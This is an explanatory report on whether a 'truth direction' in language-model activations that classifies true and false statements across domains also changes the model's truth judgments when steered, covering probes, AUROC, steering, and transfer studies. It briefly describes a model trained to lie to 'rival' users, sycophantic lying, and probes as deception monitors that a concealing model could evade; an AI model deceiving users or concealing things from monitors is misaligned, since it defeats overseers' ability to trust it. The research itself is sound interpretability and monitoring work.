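# Does a truth direction that classifies across domains also change a model's truth judgments across domains?

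## The question and the terms it uses

A large language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. In many models, one direction in the space of those numbers separates true statements from false ones, and researchers call this a truth direction. They can use it to find out whether the model represents a sentence as true, or add it to the model's internal state to try to change how the model treats the sentence.

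*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested both classification and changes to a model's judgments. One of its directions came from statements about cities, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). That direction also separates true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, which were not used to find it. Adding the city direction while the model processed a false statement such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (a *silla* is a chair) often moved the model a long way toward labeling the statement TRUE. Later studies with other directions and other tests found weaker effects, including some that moved judgments the opposite way from what was intended. The general question is whether a direction that classifies truth across many subjects will therefore also change truth judgments across them.

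### Reading an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations.

Most of the experiments use activations from the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the internals of language models, explained in 2021 that each attention or feed-forward layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and adds its output back. The activation at a given depth is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. An experimenter who adds a vector to the stream uses the same operation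 as the layers, but the result may not be a state the model would ever reach by itself.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. A linear probe has a direction *w* and scores an activation *h* by the dot product *w*·*h*. With *w* = (1, 0) and *h* = (3, 7), the score is 3, and the 7 does not affect it. In this report, "reading" means projecting an activation onto a direction to get this score.

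The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random true item above a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, so flipping the sign of *w* makes it almost perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that scores every true statement slightly above every false one gets the same 1 as a probe with a wide gap.

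There are several ways to choose *w*. The mean difference, which Marks and Tegmark call the mass-mean direction, is the average activation of the true items minus that of the false items. If the averages are (3, 5) and (1, 4), the mean difference is (2, 1). The discriminant direction is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which corrects for the spread within each class. If the two axes are uncorrelated within each class and have variances of 4 and 1, (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), which gives more weight to the axis with less variance. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them with a higher AUROC than the projection onto the discriminant direction. If that shared covariance has the same variance in every direction, the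 two directions are the same, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains. Many studies instead fit *w* by logistic regression, which searches numerically for a direction that predicts the labels.

### Writing to an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run and measures the change in output. Marks and Tegmark gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B two labeled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then swapped in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and one layer at a time. If a swap raised the probability of TRUE relative to FALSE, the activation at that token and layer had some influence on the verdict. The method does not require a truth direction, but it cannot isolate one by itself because each swap replaces the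 whole activation, including everything else it encodes.

Steering adds a scaled direction *v* to a model's activation *h* while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. This report also calls this "writing along a direction". The number α sets the size and sign of the push. For example, if *h* = (3, 7), *v* = (1, 0) and α = −2, the new activation is (1, 7). Studies differ in how they set the size. Marks and Tegmark scaled the push to move the average false statement to the probe score that the average true statement had before steering. Sadeghi and Becker made the push proportional to the length of *h*.

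To express the result, Marks and Tegmark use the normalized indirect effect (NIE), the share of the gap between the model's verdicts on true and false statements that an intervention closes. The verdict is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. For an attempt to make false statements pass as true,

NIE = (false statements after steering − false statements before) / (true statements before − false statements before).

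If the averages before steering are −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and steering raises the false average to +0.3, the NIE is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75. An NIE of 0 means steering has no effect, and 1 means it closes the whole gap. The NIE measures the shift in the average, not how many answers change, so a rise from −0.6 to −0.1 gives an NIE of about 0.42 even though the model may still answer FALSE every time.

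A strong enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output, so the better experiments also measure the side effect, which is how much the push changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. Sadeghi and Becker compare the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences with and without the push. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0 when the predictions are unchanged. They compare directions at an equal side effect so that none looks better merely because it disturbs the model more, but they caution that equal disturbance on neutral sentences need not mean equal disturbance on the task.

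Another check is to steer with random directions, since adding any vector could shift truth judgments just by disturbing the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal. The learned vectors had a clear average effect on the target behavior, while random vectors of the same length had almost none.

### The inference under examination

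A domain is a kind of statement or task, such as geography, arithmetic, fiction or sycophantic answers. In two lines, the inference runs:

The inference in question is that if a direction *v* classifies truth in every domain, then changing a model's activations along *v* shifts its truth judgments in every domain.

The first line states classifier-level generality, and the second states causal generality, which requires the shift to go the intended way. The vector *v* is the same throughout. The claim that each domain has its own working direction would be weaker. In practice, "every domain" means every domain that somebody has tested. A domain-general direction separates true from false in all of those domains, while a domain-specific direction does so in only one.

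Classifying across domains requires only a correlation in unaltered activations, which a researcher can measure from saved activations without running the model again. Testing whether the direction changes the model's truth judgments requires altering the activations and running the later layers on them, because AUROC, however high, does not measure the model's response to that change.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones does not necessarily affect the model's truth judgments. Layers read the residual stream through linear projections, and a linear probe is also a linear projection, so a later layer could read whatever a probe can, but it may not. A direction can score well because it picks up variation that correlates with truth, or because it picks up a truth signal that no later layer uses. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) recovers a true value from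 a model's activations with an AUROC of 1.000, but claims only that the value is decodable and leaves open whether the model uses it. Researchers are often less strict in practice, and Sadeghi and Becker observe that steering methods frequently use a probe's direction unchanged.

### Three ways a context can be new

When a study reports that a direction works in a new context, "new" may refer to the subject matter of the statement, the text around it, or the behavior the experimenter measures.

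The most familiar kind of domain change is a change in subject matter, such as moving from cities to Spanish words. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of statements, spanning definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). This range begins to stretch the meaning of "true", since the sentence about Frodo is true only within a story. Marks and Tegmark use only plain factual statements and set aside correct question answering, deception, and compliance (such as obeying an instruction to answer incorrectly).

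The text around a statement can change while the fact stays the same. In Jayabahu's experiments, the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The ally and rival versions of a prompt differ by one word. For a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning to lie to rivals, a probe fitted on ally prompts scored an AUROC of about 0.006 on rival prompts, an almost complete reversal. On ally prompts, the true value and the value to be reported are the same, so the probe's training data could not determine which of the two it learned to detect.

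More natural context also affects truth probes and directions. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that preceding sentences often change a probe's output even when they should have no bearing on whether the next sentence is true. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the difference between activations for true and false statements with and without a supporting passage in four models. The two difference vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and closest to aligned in middle layers, but on average they never fully aligned. A direction extracted without context may therefore be somewhat misaligned for the same statement when context is added.

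The experiments on truth measure three main kinds of behavior. The first is a TRUE/FALSE verdict, where the model labels a statement it is given. The second is a choice of answer, where researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct and an incorrect reply. Ying and colleagues, for example, pair the right answer to a factual question with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. The third is free text, which the model writes and a person or a second model grades.

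An effect on one of these need not carry over to another. Raj chose his steering settings on two-option multiple-choice questions, then tested them on free-form writing, with a language model grading the target behavior from 0 to 4. The effect carried over for sycophancy, with average scores of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. It did not carry over for hallucination, where the score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice test scores a single answer token, whereas in actual use the effect has to hold across a whole response. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives this as its reason for testing both formats. The effect can also change between writing tasks. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors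 for style traits behaved quite differently in summaries and emails than in the setting that produced them.

What counts as success also depends on the kind of behavior being tested. In the experiment with Spanish words, steering a false statement succeeds if the model then judges it true. In a test of answer choice, steering succeeds if the model comes to favor the right answer. The first measures whether the direction changes how the model classifies a claim it is given, while the second measures whether it changes what the model is inclined to assert. A model could well do these two things by different means.

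I suspect that many apparent conflicts in this literature are of this sort.

Marks and Tegmark changed activations at the end of a statement and measured whether the model judged it true or false. Ying and colleagues changed one layer's output, measured the model's preference between two answers, and found that a domain-general direction slightly weakened the preference for the correct one. The two studies differ in model, subject, method of finding the direction, and behavior measured, so both results can be correct. Some test sets also differ from plain factual statements in several ways at once. The sycophancy set of Ying and colleagues uses science and mathematics questions, adds a user's biography and stated opinion, and tests whether the model has dropped its earlier answer. If a probe trained on plain factual statements fails on this set, the failure alone is not enough to identify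 which difference caused it.

### What depends on the answer

A direction that classifies statements as true or false is useful for monitoring even if intervening on it doesn't change the model's truth judgments. Researchers have proposed probes as detectors of deception because they take little compute and don't change the model. Anthropic argued on its Alignment Science blog in 2026 that a reliable lie detector would make concealment harder without making a model aligned, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

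Correcting a model is a separate task from monitoring it, and *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) evaluates both. Correcting a model by steering requires a direction that changes its answers. A faulty monitor raises a false alarm or misses a lie, but a faulty steering vector alters the model's answers and perhaps its other abilities too. Raj selected settings that kept losses on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems outside those benchmarks still fell by about ten points on average. Ying and colleagues conclude that universal truth directions may be enough for monitoring, while reliable intervention seems to need domain-specific ones. Sadeghi and Becker recommend only that anyone who wants to steer with a probe's direction first check how well it steers.

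## Why a direction can read truth without changing it

A probe's score depends only on the activations, while the effect of steering also depends on the later layers. This difference can be stated exactly in mathematical terms when the steering push is very small.

### The effect of a small step

Let *y* be the output measure, for example the log-probability of TRUE minus the log-probability of FALSE. If the rest of the prompt stays the same, *y* is a function of the activation *h* at one token and one layer. The gradient of *y*, written *g* here, lists how fast *y* rises as each coordinate of *h* increases. A small step α along a direction *v* changes the output by

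change in *y* ≈ α (*v* · *g*).

Suppose the gradient is *g* = (0.5, −2). A step of 0.1 along (1, 0) raises *y* by 0.05, while a step of the same length along (0.6, 0.8) lowers it by 0.13. The gradient also depends on the whole prompt, so the same direction can raise *y* in one prompt and lower it in another.

AUROC depends only on the scores *v*·*h* of unaltered activations, not on *g*. If someone replaced every layer after layer 14 with layers that give the same output for any input, the activations at layer 14 and the AUROC of every probe there would stay the same, but the gradient would be zero in every direction. A classifier result therefore constrains how activations are distributed along *v* but not the gradient, and testing the probe in more domains would still not measure the gradient.

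Training probably creates some relation between how well a direction classifies truth and how much it affects the model's truth judgments, because it adjusts the later layers to use whatever in the residual stream helps predict text. A direction with a clear truth signal is therefore a sensible first candidate for steering, but experiments are needed to show how often such candidates work.

The formula holds only for small steps, and a push strong enough to change a verdict can move the activation to where the gradient is different. Step lengths also can't be compared directly across models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, a typical activation has a length of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and about 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a step of length 1 is large in Llama and negligible in Gemma.

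### Filters and patterns

Even when the later layers use the truth signal, the best classifier's direction may be a poor one to push along, because of how a classifier deals with noise.

Suppose the activations of true and false statements are both Gaussian, with the same within-class covariance matrix Σ and a mean difference δ. Take one random true item and one random false item and subtract their scores along *w*. The result has mean *w*·δ and variance 2*w*ᵀΣ*w*, and AUROC is the chance that it is positive:

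AUROC = Φ(*w*·δ / √(2*w*ᵀΣ*w*)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best reader is the *w* that makes the ratio in brackets as large as possible. To find it, change coordinates so that the within-class spread is the same in every direction, a step that statisticians call whitening. No direction is then noisier than another, and the best reader points straight along the whitened mean difference. Translated back to the original coordinates, it is Σ⁻¹δ, the discriminant direction. Marks and Tegmark describe their corrected probe in this way, and they prove that logistic regression arrives at the same direction when it has unlimited data of this kind.

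Neuroscientists found before language model researchers did that a classifier's large weights don't necessarily show where a signal is. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two sensors. One picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first although it records none of the brain signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

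Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the way the signal shows up across the sensors a pattern, which here is (1, 0). A filter has to amplify the signal and also cancel the noise, and cancelling the noise tilts it away from the pattern. For a single linear filter *w*, the matching pattern is proportional to Σₓ*w*, where Σₓ is the covariance of the data pooled across both classes.

Applied to the discriminant direction, this formula returns the mean difference, as Sadeghi and Becker point out. If a share π of the items are true, the pooled covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹δ gives

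(1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ,

which is a positive number times δ. The discriminant direction is the filter for truth, and the mean difference is its pattern.

The classifier weights *w* and the pattern point in the same direction when the covariance matrix stretches *w* without turning it, as happens when the sensors are uncorrelated and equally variable. Haufe and colleagues say that sensors are rarely uncorrelated in real brain recordings. In their simulation of 100 datasets with 64 sensors each, the patterns they recovered from classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 or more, while the raw weights correlated with it at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the fitting method.

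Adding a filter to an activation pushes it partly along the noise-canceling components, where true and false statements do not differ. Adding the pattern makes a false statement's activation look more like a true one's. This is a good reason to steer with the mean difference, but it doesn't guarantee that steering will work, because the pattern also comes from unaltered data. Haufe and colleagues note that a researcher who controls brain activity and measures behavior needs a model of how the behavior depends on the activity. In steering, which is an experiment of that kind, the gradient describes how activations affect the output, whereas the mean difference describes how truth shows up in activations.

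### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with a mean difference of (1, 0), a within-class variance of 1 in each coordinate, and a within-class covariance of 0.9. The second coordinate can't separate true from false statements by itself because its average is the same for both, but its noise closely tracks the noise in the first. The discriminant direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), which subtracts most of that noise.

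Both directions have *w*·δ = 1, so their scores differ only in within-class variance. The score along the mean difference has a variance of 1, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1/√2), or about 0.76. The score along (1, −0.9) has a variance of 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1/√0.38), or about 0.95.

Now suppose the later layers add the two coordinates, so that the gradient is (1, 1). A unit step along the mean difference raises the output by 1. The discriminant direction, which is a much better classifier, is (0.743, −0.669) at unit length. A unit step along it raises the output by 0.743 − 0.669 = 0.074, less than a thirteenth as much.

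This outcome depends entirely on the gradient the example assumes. The table shows the effect of a unit step for three hypothetical sets of later layers that all receive the same activations.

| Direction | AUROC | Effect if gradient is (1, 1) | Effect if gradient is (1, −0.9) | Effect if gradient is (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discriminant, (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.074 | 1.35 | −0.59 |
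| Second coordinate, (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1 | −0.9 | 2 |

In one case, the best classifier is also the stronger of the first two directions at steering the output. In another it barely steers the output, and in the third it pushes the output the wrong way. These cases can't be told apart by looking at the activations.

A trained model could still read along (1, 1), even though that direction has an AUROC of only 0.64 in this example. If the model had learned from this dataset alone, training should have favored later layers that cancel the noise. But later layers have to handle every kind of text, and the discriminant direction depends on the covariance in whichever dataset a researcher collected. Noise among statements about cities may be important information elsewhere. Haufe and colleagues report that even recordings of the same person in the same session often give considerably different filters,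 while the patterns stay relatively stable.

The mean difference δ has the same effect in all three columns. This is because, when the later layers are linear, adding δ changes the output by *g*·δ, which is also the difference between the average outputs for true and false statements. If the layers are nonlinear but the true and false activations have the same distribution apart from a shift, adding δ to every false activation gives the false statements the distribution of the true ones. Layers that receive only this activation then produce the same average output for both. In a real model, however, later layers also receive the activations of other tokens, which still encode the original false statement, and the two distributions usually differ in more than their average.

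Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of the first-order account, in which only the part of a push that lies along the mean difference affects behavior. This version predicts that a direction's effect is proportional to the cosine of its angle with the mean difference, multiplied by how hard the researcher can push before side effects reach a fixed level. Across 14 directions, for truthfulness and for sentiment, in three models, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The directions at the probe end of the range had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46, so real probe directions can be tilted much further from the mean difference than the one in the example, whose cosine is 0.74.

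A high correlation means that the prediction gets the shape of the curve right, but the predicted effect sizes were sometimes far off. In Llama, one intermediate direction for truthfulness was predicted to have 0.74 times the effect of the mean difference, and the measured ratio was also 0.74. In Gemma, the predicted ratio for the corresponding direction was 0.53, but the measured ratio was 1.07. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the Gemma mismatch to a large component of the model's mean difference that contributes to neither classification nor steering.

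### Other causes

One truth direction may steer worse than another because it is tilted toward canceling noise. That tilt does not explain why a direction that classifies in every domain might have little or no effect in some of them, but several other causes could.

A direction may pick up a correlate of truth that later layers don't use. Marks and Tegmark give "close association" as a possible example. Beijing and China are closely associated, which goes along with truth in "The city of Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "The city of Beijing is not in China", so a probe trained on both kinds of sentence can't rely on association. Testing on more domains rules out correlates that fail in some of them, but not a correlate that holds in every domain tested. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot separate truth from being commonly believed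 or being verifiable. If a model represented "commonly believed" along *v* and used something else to judge truth, *v* would classify well in every domain tested and have a gradient of zero.

The model may also hold several copies of the truth signal, which could lie along different directions of one activation or in the activations of different tokens. If three copies contribute equally to the output, each can classify perfectly, but reversing one closes only a third of the gap between true and false statements, for a normalized indirect effect of 1/3. If the later layers instead use the majority value of the three copies, reversing one changes nothing, although reversing two would flip the judgment. A weak steering result therefore shows only that the model does not depend on that copy alone, and the model may still rely heavily on truth.

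Later layers may use a direction in some contexts and not in others. The truth of an earlier sentence is less useful for continuing a story than for completing a prompt that ends with "This statement is:". The tokens that hold the information can also differ between domains. Marks and Tegmark patched activations in three sizes of LLaMA-2 and found that the 7B and 13B models gather information about a whole statement at the punctuation that ends it. The 70B model did this for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. An intervention at the full stop could therefore work in one domain and fail in the other, even if both domains had the same truth direction.

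A small change to the prompt may be enough to weaken a direction's effect on truthfulness. In one comparison, Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the prompt they used for steering Gemma, and the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19. They also changed the separator between question and answer, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop.

Part of the variation can come from measuring the effect as a change in probability. Suppose a push always adds 2 to the log-odds of TRUE. If the log-odds start at −1, the probability of TRUE rises from 27% to 73%. If they start at −5, it rises from 0.7% to 4.7%. A direction can therefore seem to have less effect in one domain only because the model's initial answers there were more confident.

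A different problem arises in question answering. Adding one constant vector can push every TRUE/FALSE verdict toward TRUE, but it doesn't help the model choose the correct answer from two options, because it makes both seem truer. Suppose the model prefers answers with higher truth scores, and the correct answer scores 2 while the wrong one scores 1. Adding 5 to both gives 7 and 6, so the difference that determines the model's preference is still 1.

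Steering can still help here, but only indirectly. The vector might make the model answer more carefully, using what it already knows, or it might favor some trait that correct answers happen to share. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods. They added the same vector from the end of the prompt through each candidate answer. With side effects held at a small fixed level, the mean-difference vector raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one by 0.33 to 0.60, depending on the model, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.4 to 1.8. Because both the directions and the test questions came from TruthfulQA, a trait shared by its correct answers could explain part of the gain.

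### Directions that write without reading

It is just as easy to construct a direction that changes the output without separating true from false statements. In the worked example, the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.5 because its average is the same for true and false statements. When the output's gradient is (1, 1), a unit step along this coordinate changes the output as much as a unit step along the mean difference.

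Some direction may produce a response bias, making a model more likely to answer TRUE whatever the statement. If all the statements come with the same prompt, their activations hardly vary along this direction, and any variation need not correlate with truth. A probe would then find no truth signal there, but steering along the direction would change the model's verdicts. An experimenter who saw only the steering result could easily mistake this direction for a truth direction.

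Marks and Tegmark unexpectedly found a direction that classifies truth poorly but still changes a model's truth judgments. As a control, they used text that makes no factual claim and ended each passage with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The difference between the mean activations of the two groups gives a direction that tracks how probable a text is. This direction classified truth poorly on average, and worse than chance on some datasets. But when they added it to false statements about Spanish words in LLaMA-2-13B, the normalized indirect effect was 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the direction learned from statements about cities. They list the reason among their open questions.

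The result is less surprising because the probability direction changed the model's truth judgments on plain statements about Spanish words, which the probability probe also classifies accurately. Among those statements, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text correlate at 0.95. The probe fails on others, such as negated statements, where the correlation can be strongly negative. Marks and Tegmark did not report the intervention on negated statements, which would have been a more telling test.

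### When the inference would hold

We could infer that a direction *v* that classifies truth in a domain also steers the model's truth judgments there if both the model's behavior tracks truth in that domain and all the truth information that reaches the output passes through *v* at the point where the researcher intervenes.

Some algebra shows why. Let *G* be the average output for true statements minus the average for false ones in some domain, and let *v* have length 1. Split the mean difference in that domain into a part along *v*, of size *a*, and a remainder *r* at right angles to it. If the later layers are linear, then

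*G* = *a*(*v*·*g*) + *r*·*g* + *B*,

where *B* is the contribution of truth information that bypasses this activation, for example through other tokens. A successful probe shows that *a* is positive, at least when the two classes have similar distributions. Behavior that tracks truth means that *G* is positive. If no truth information reaches the output by another route, *r*·*g* and *B* are both zero. What remains is *v*·*g* = *G*/*a*, which has to be positive, and a push of size *a* closes the whole gap.

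For example, suppose the gap *G* is 1.2 and true statements score 2 higher along *v* than false ones. If *v* accounts for the whole gap, each unit of push along *v* raises the output by 0.6. If a different direction in the same activation contributes 1.5 to the gap, *v* must contribute −0.3, and each unit of push along *v* lowers the output by 0.15. The model's verdicts and the probe are as accurate in the second case as in the first, but steering along *v* has the opposite effect.

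The first condition fails when a model knowingly gives false answers. If its later layers take the truth value along *v* and invert it to produce a lie, pushing toward "true" moves the answer further from the truth. The model that Jayabahu studied, which learned to lie to rivals, may do this, but nobody has shown that it uses the value the probe recovers.

The second condition is demanding because it has to hold separately in every domain. It is also stricter than steering requires, since a direction that carries only half of the truth signal can still steer well if that half pushes the model's judgments the right way. A researcher can test the condition by removing the component along *v* and checking whether the gap between true and false statements disappears. A probe alone cannot test it, because *r*·*g* and *B* both depend on the later layers. With nonlinear layers, the slope in the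 formula is at best an average, and individual statements can respond differently.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) works out an exact link between reading and writing for the final step of a language model, in which the model turns its last activation into probabilities for the next word. The activation for a context is a vector λ, each word *y* has a vector γ(*y*), and the probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ·γ(*y*)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")). Their gradient with respect to λ is the difference between the two word vectors, which is the same in every context.

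In their account, a concept is something that a pair of words can isolate, as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" isolate male versus female. If the difference between the two words points the same way in every such pair, that shared direction can be used to read the concept. The product of this direction with λ gives the log-odds of the female word against the male one, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair.

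Park and colleagues define a second vector for changing the model's output. It is the direction of the difference between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," that differ only in gender. They prove that adding this vector raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as English versus French. They call such concepts causally separable. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this lack of effect on other concepts in its definition of a linear representation, so a direction that changes them would not qualify.

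Adding the reading direction itself would also raise the odds of "queen", because the dot product of a vector with itself is positive. At this last step, then, adding a reading direction taken from the model's own output weights always changes the property it reads, though it might also change the language or capitalization of the next word.

The usual dot product is the wrong tool for relating the two vectors. Doubling one coordinate of every word vector and halving the same coordinate of every context vector λ would change the angles between the word vectors, but every product λ·γ(*y*), and so every prediction of the model, would stay the same. Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix *A* and the context vectors by the inverse of its transpose also preserves the predictions. Whether a reader and a writer are the same vector therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that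 the model's outputs do not determine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more broadly that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Park and colleagues replace the dot product with a "causal inner product," under which the vectors for causally separable concepts are at right angles. If *M* is the matrix of this product, the vector to add to change a concept is *M* times the vector used to read it. In their experiments, *M* is the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The formula resembles the one for the discriminant direction, but it uses the covariance of word vectors instead of activations, and it gives the vector to add, not the one to read with.

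In a test of this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, all but one of 27 concepts (thing versus part) appeared to have a shared direction. For the prompt "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "King" relative to "king" did not change.

The link requires that the concept's value be readable from the next word alone, and that each concept have enough causally separable concepts for their readers and its own to span the whole space. The formula for *M* also assumes that, for a random word from the vocabulary, its position on one concept is independent of its position on a separable one. These assumptions still leave one free parameter per dimension of the space. Park and colleagues set all of these parameters to 1 and say that they have no principle for a unique choice.

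*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes the evidence, arguing that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Many would arise by chance alone, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Two concepts being nearly orthogonal is therefore weak support for the theory. The steering results do not depend on this point.

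The theorem does not cover truth probes, for two reasons. First, most truth probes use activations from the middle of the model, where many nonlinear layers still separate the activation from the output, and Park and colleagues do not cover intermediate layers. Second, the truth of a statement is not a property of the next word. The closest next-word property is the choice between the words TRUE and FALSE, and the direction that reads this choice is the difference between their two word vectors. That direction detects the verdict the model is about to give, whether or not the verdict is correct. A truth probe is instead trained on labels that researchers assign, and it can pick up anything in the activations that correlates with those labels. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French trained on text in which the French passages are more often about men. The probe could come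 to use gender, while the direction from matched word pairs would not.

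## How far truth classifiers generalize

Researchers look for a direction that classifies truth in every domain in two ways, and they call success in either one generalization. Some train a probe on a single domain and test whether it transfers to different domains. Others train one probe on all the domains together and test it on new examples from those same domains.

If a probe trained only on geography also classifies arithmetic, the two domains must share some readable signal. A joint probe, trained on both domains, can succeed without one, so its success supports a weaker claim. Suppose truth shifts activations by (1, 0) in statements about geography and by (0, 1) in statements about arithmetic, with little noise. The geography probe (1, 0) is at chance on arithmetic, but the joint probe (1, 1) classifies both because it is the sum of the two unrelated directions. A space with thousands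 of dimensions has room for many such sums. Leaving one domain out of the joint training is a stricter test, because no part of the probe is then fitted to that domain.

### The dispute over a universal direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used this stricter test to argue for a general direction. They wanted to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They approximate the activation of a statement as

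*h* ≈ μ + τ(*t* + *pu*),

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth therefore shifts affirmative statements along *t* + *u* and negated ones along *t* − *u*. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of *t* and *u*, while training on both kinds separates the two. In Llama 3 8B, the general direction *t* had an AUROC close to 1 on topics left out of training, whether or not the statements were negated. The direction *u* had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones.

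In *On the universal truthfulness hyperplane inside LLMs* (2024), Liu and colleagues trained probes on varied data to help them generalize. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied seven question-answering datasets and reached the opposite conclusion. Their probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology or mathematics. Training on every dataset except the target did not fix this. When they trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, which is what would happen if the tasks shared no signal. Most pairs of probes had a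 cosine below 0.5, which they call nearly orthogonal. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower cosines, none above 0.31, for three question sets in five models.

Bürger and colleagues supply statements and label them true or false, whereas Azizian and colleagues label whether the model's own answers are correct. A probe for correct answers could rely on signs of how confident the model is, and those signs may well differ between recalling a name and solving a word problem.

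### Transfer among kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested both transfer and joint training on one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They fitted logistic regression to activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the model's reply. They used the five kinds of truth and the sycophancy set described earlier, plus an "expectation-inverted" set. In this set, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request and counts as the lie.

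| Training domain | Test domain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any single domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| The five kinds of truth | Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains jointly | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

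Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical truth all transferred well to the other four kinds. This is good evidence of a shared signal, although some details of the experiment favored transfer. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of probe by how well probes transferred among these same five sets. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the claims in four of the sets and then made false versions of them, often by adding "not", so the probes could be detecting its wording as well as truth. Wording is less likely to be the whole explanation because probes also transferred to and from the ethical statements, which came from an existing benchmark.

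*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a floor, which is the score a predictor can reach from simple inputs, such as the text alone. If a classifier trained only on the text transfers as well as the probe, the probe's transfer score is not evidence that the model computes truth.

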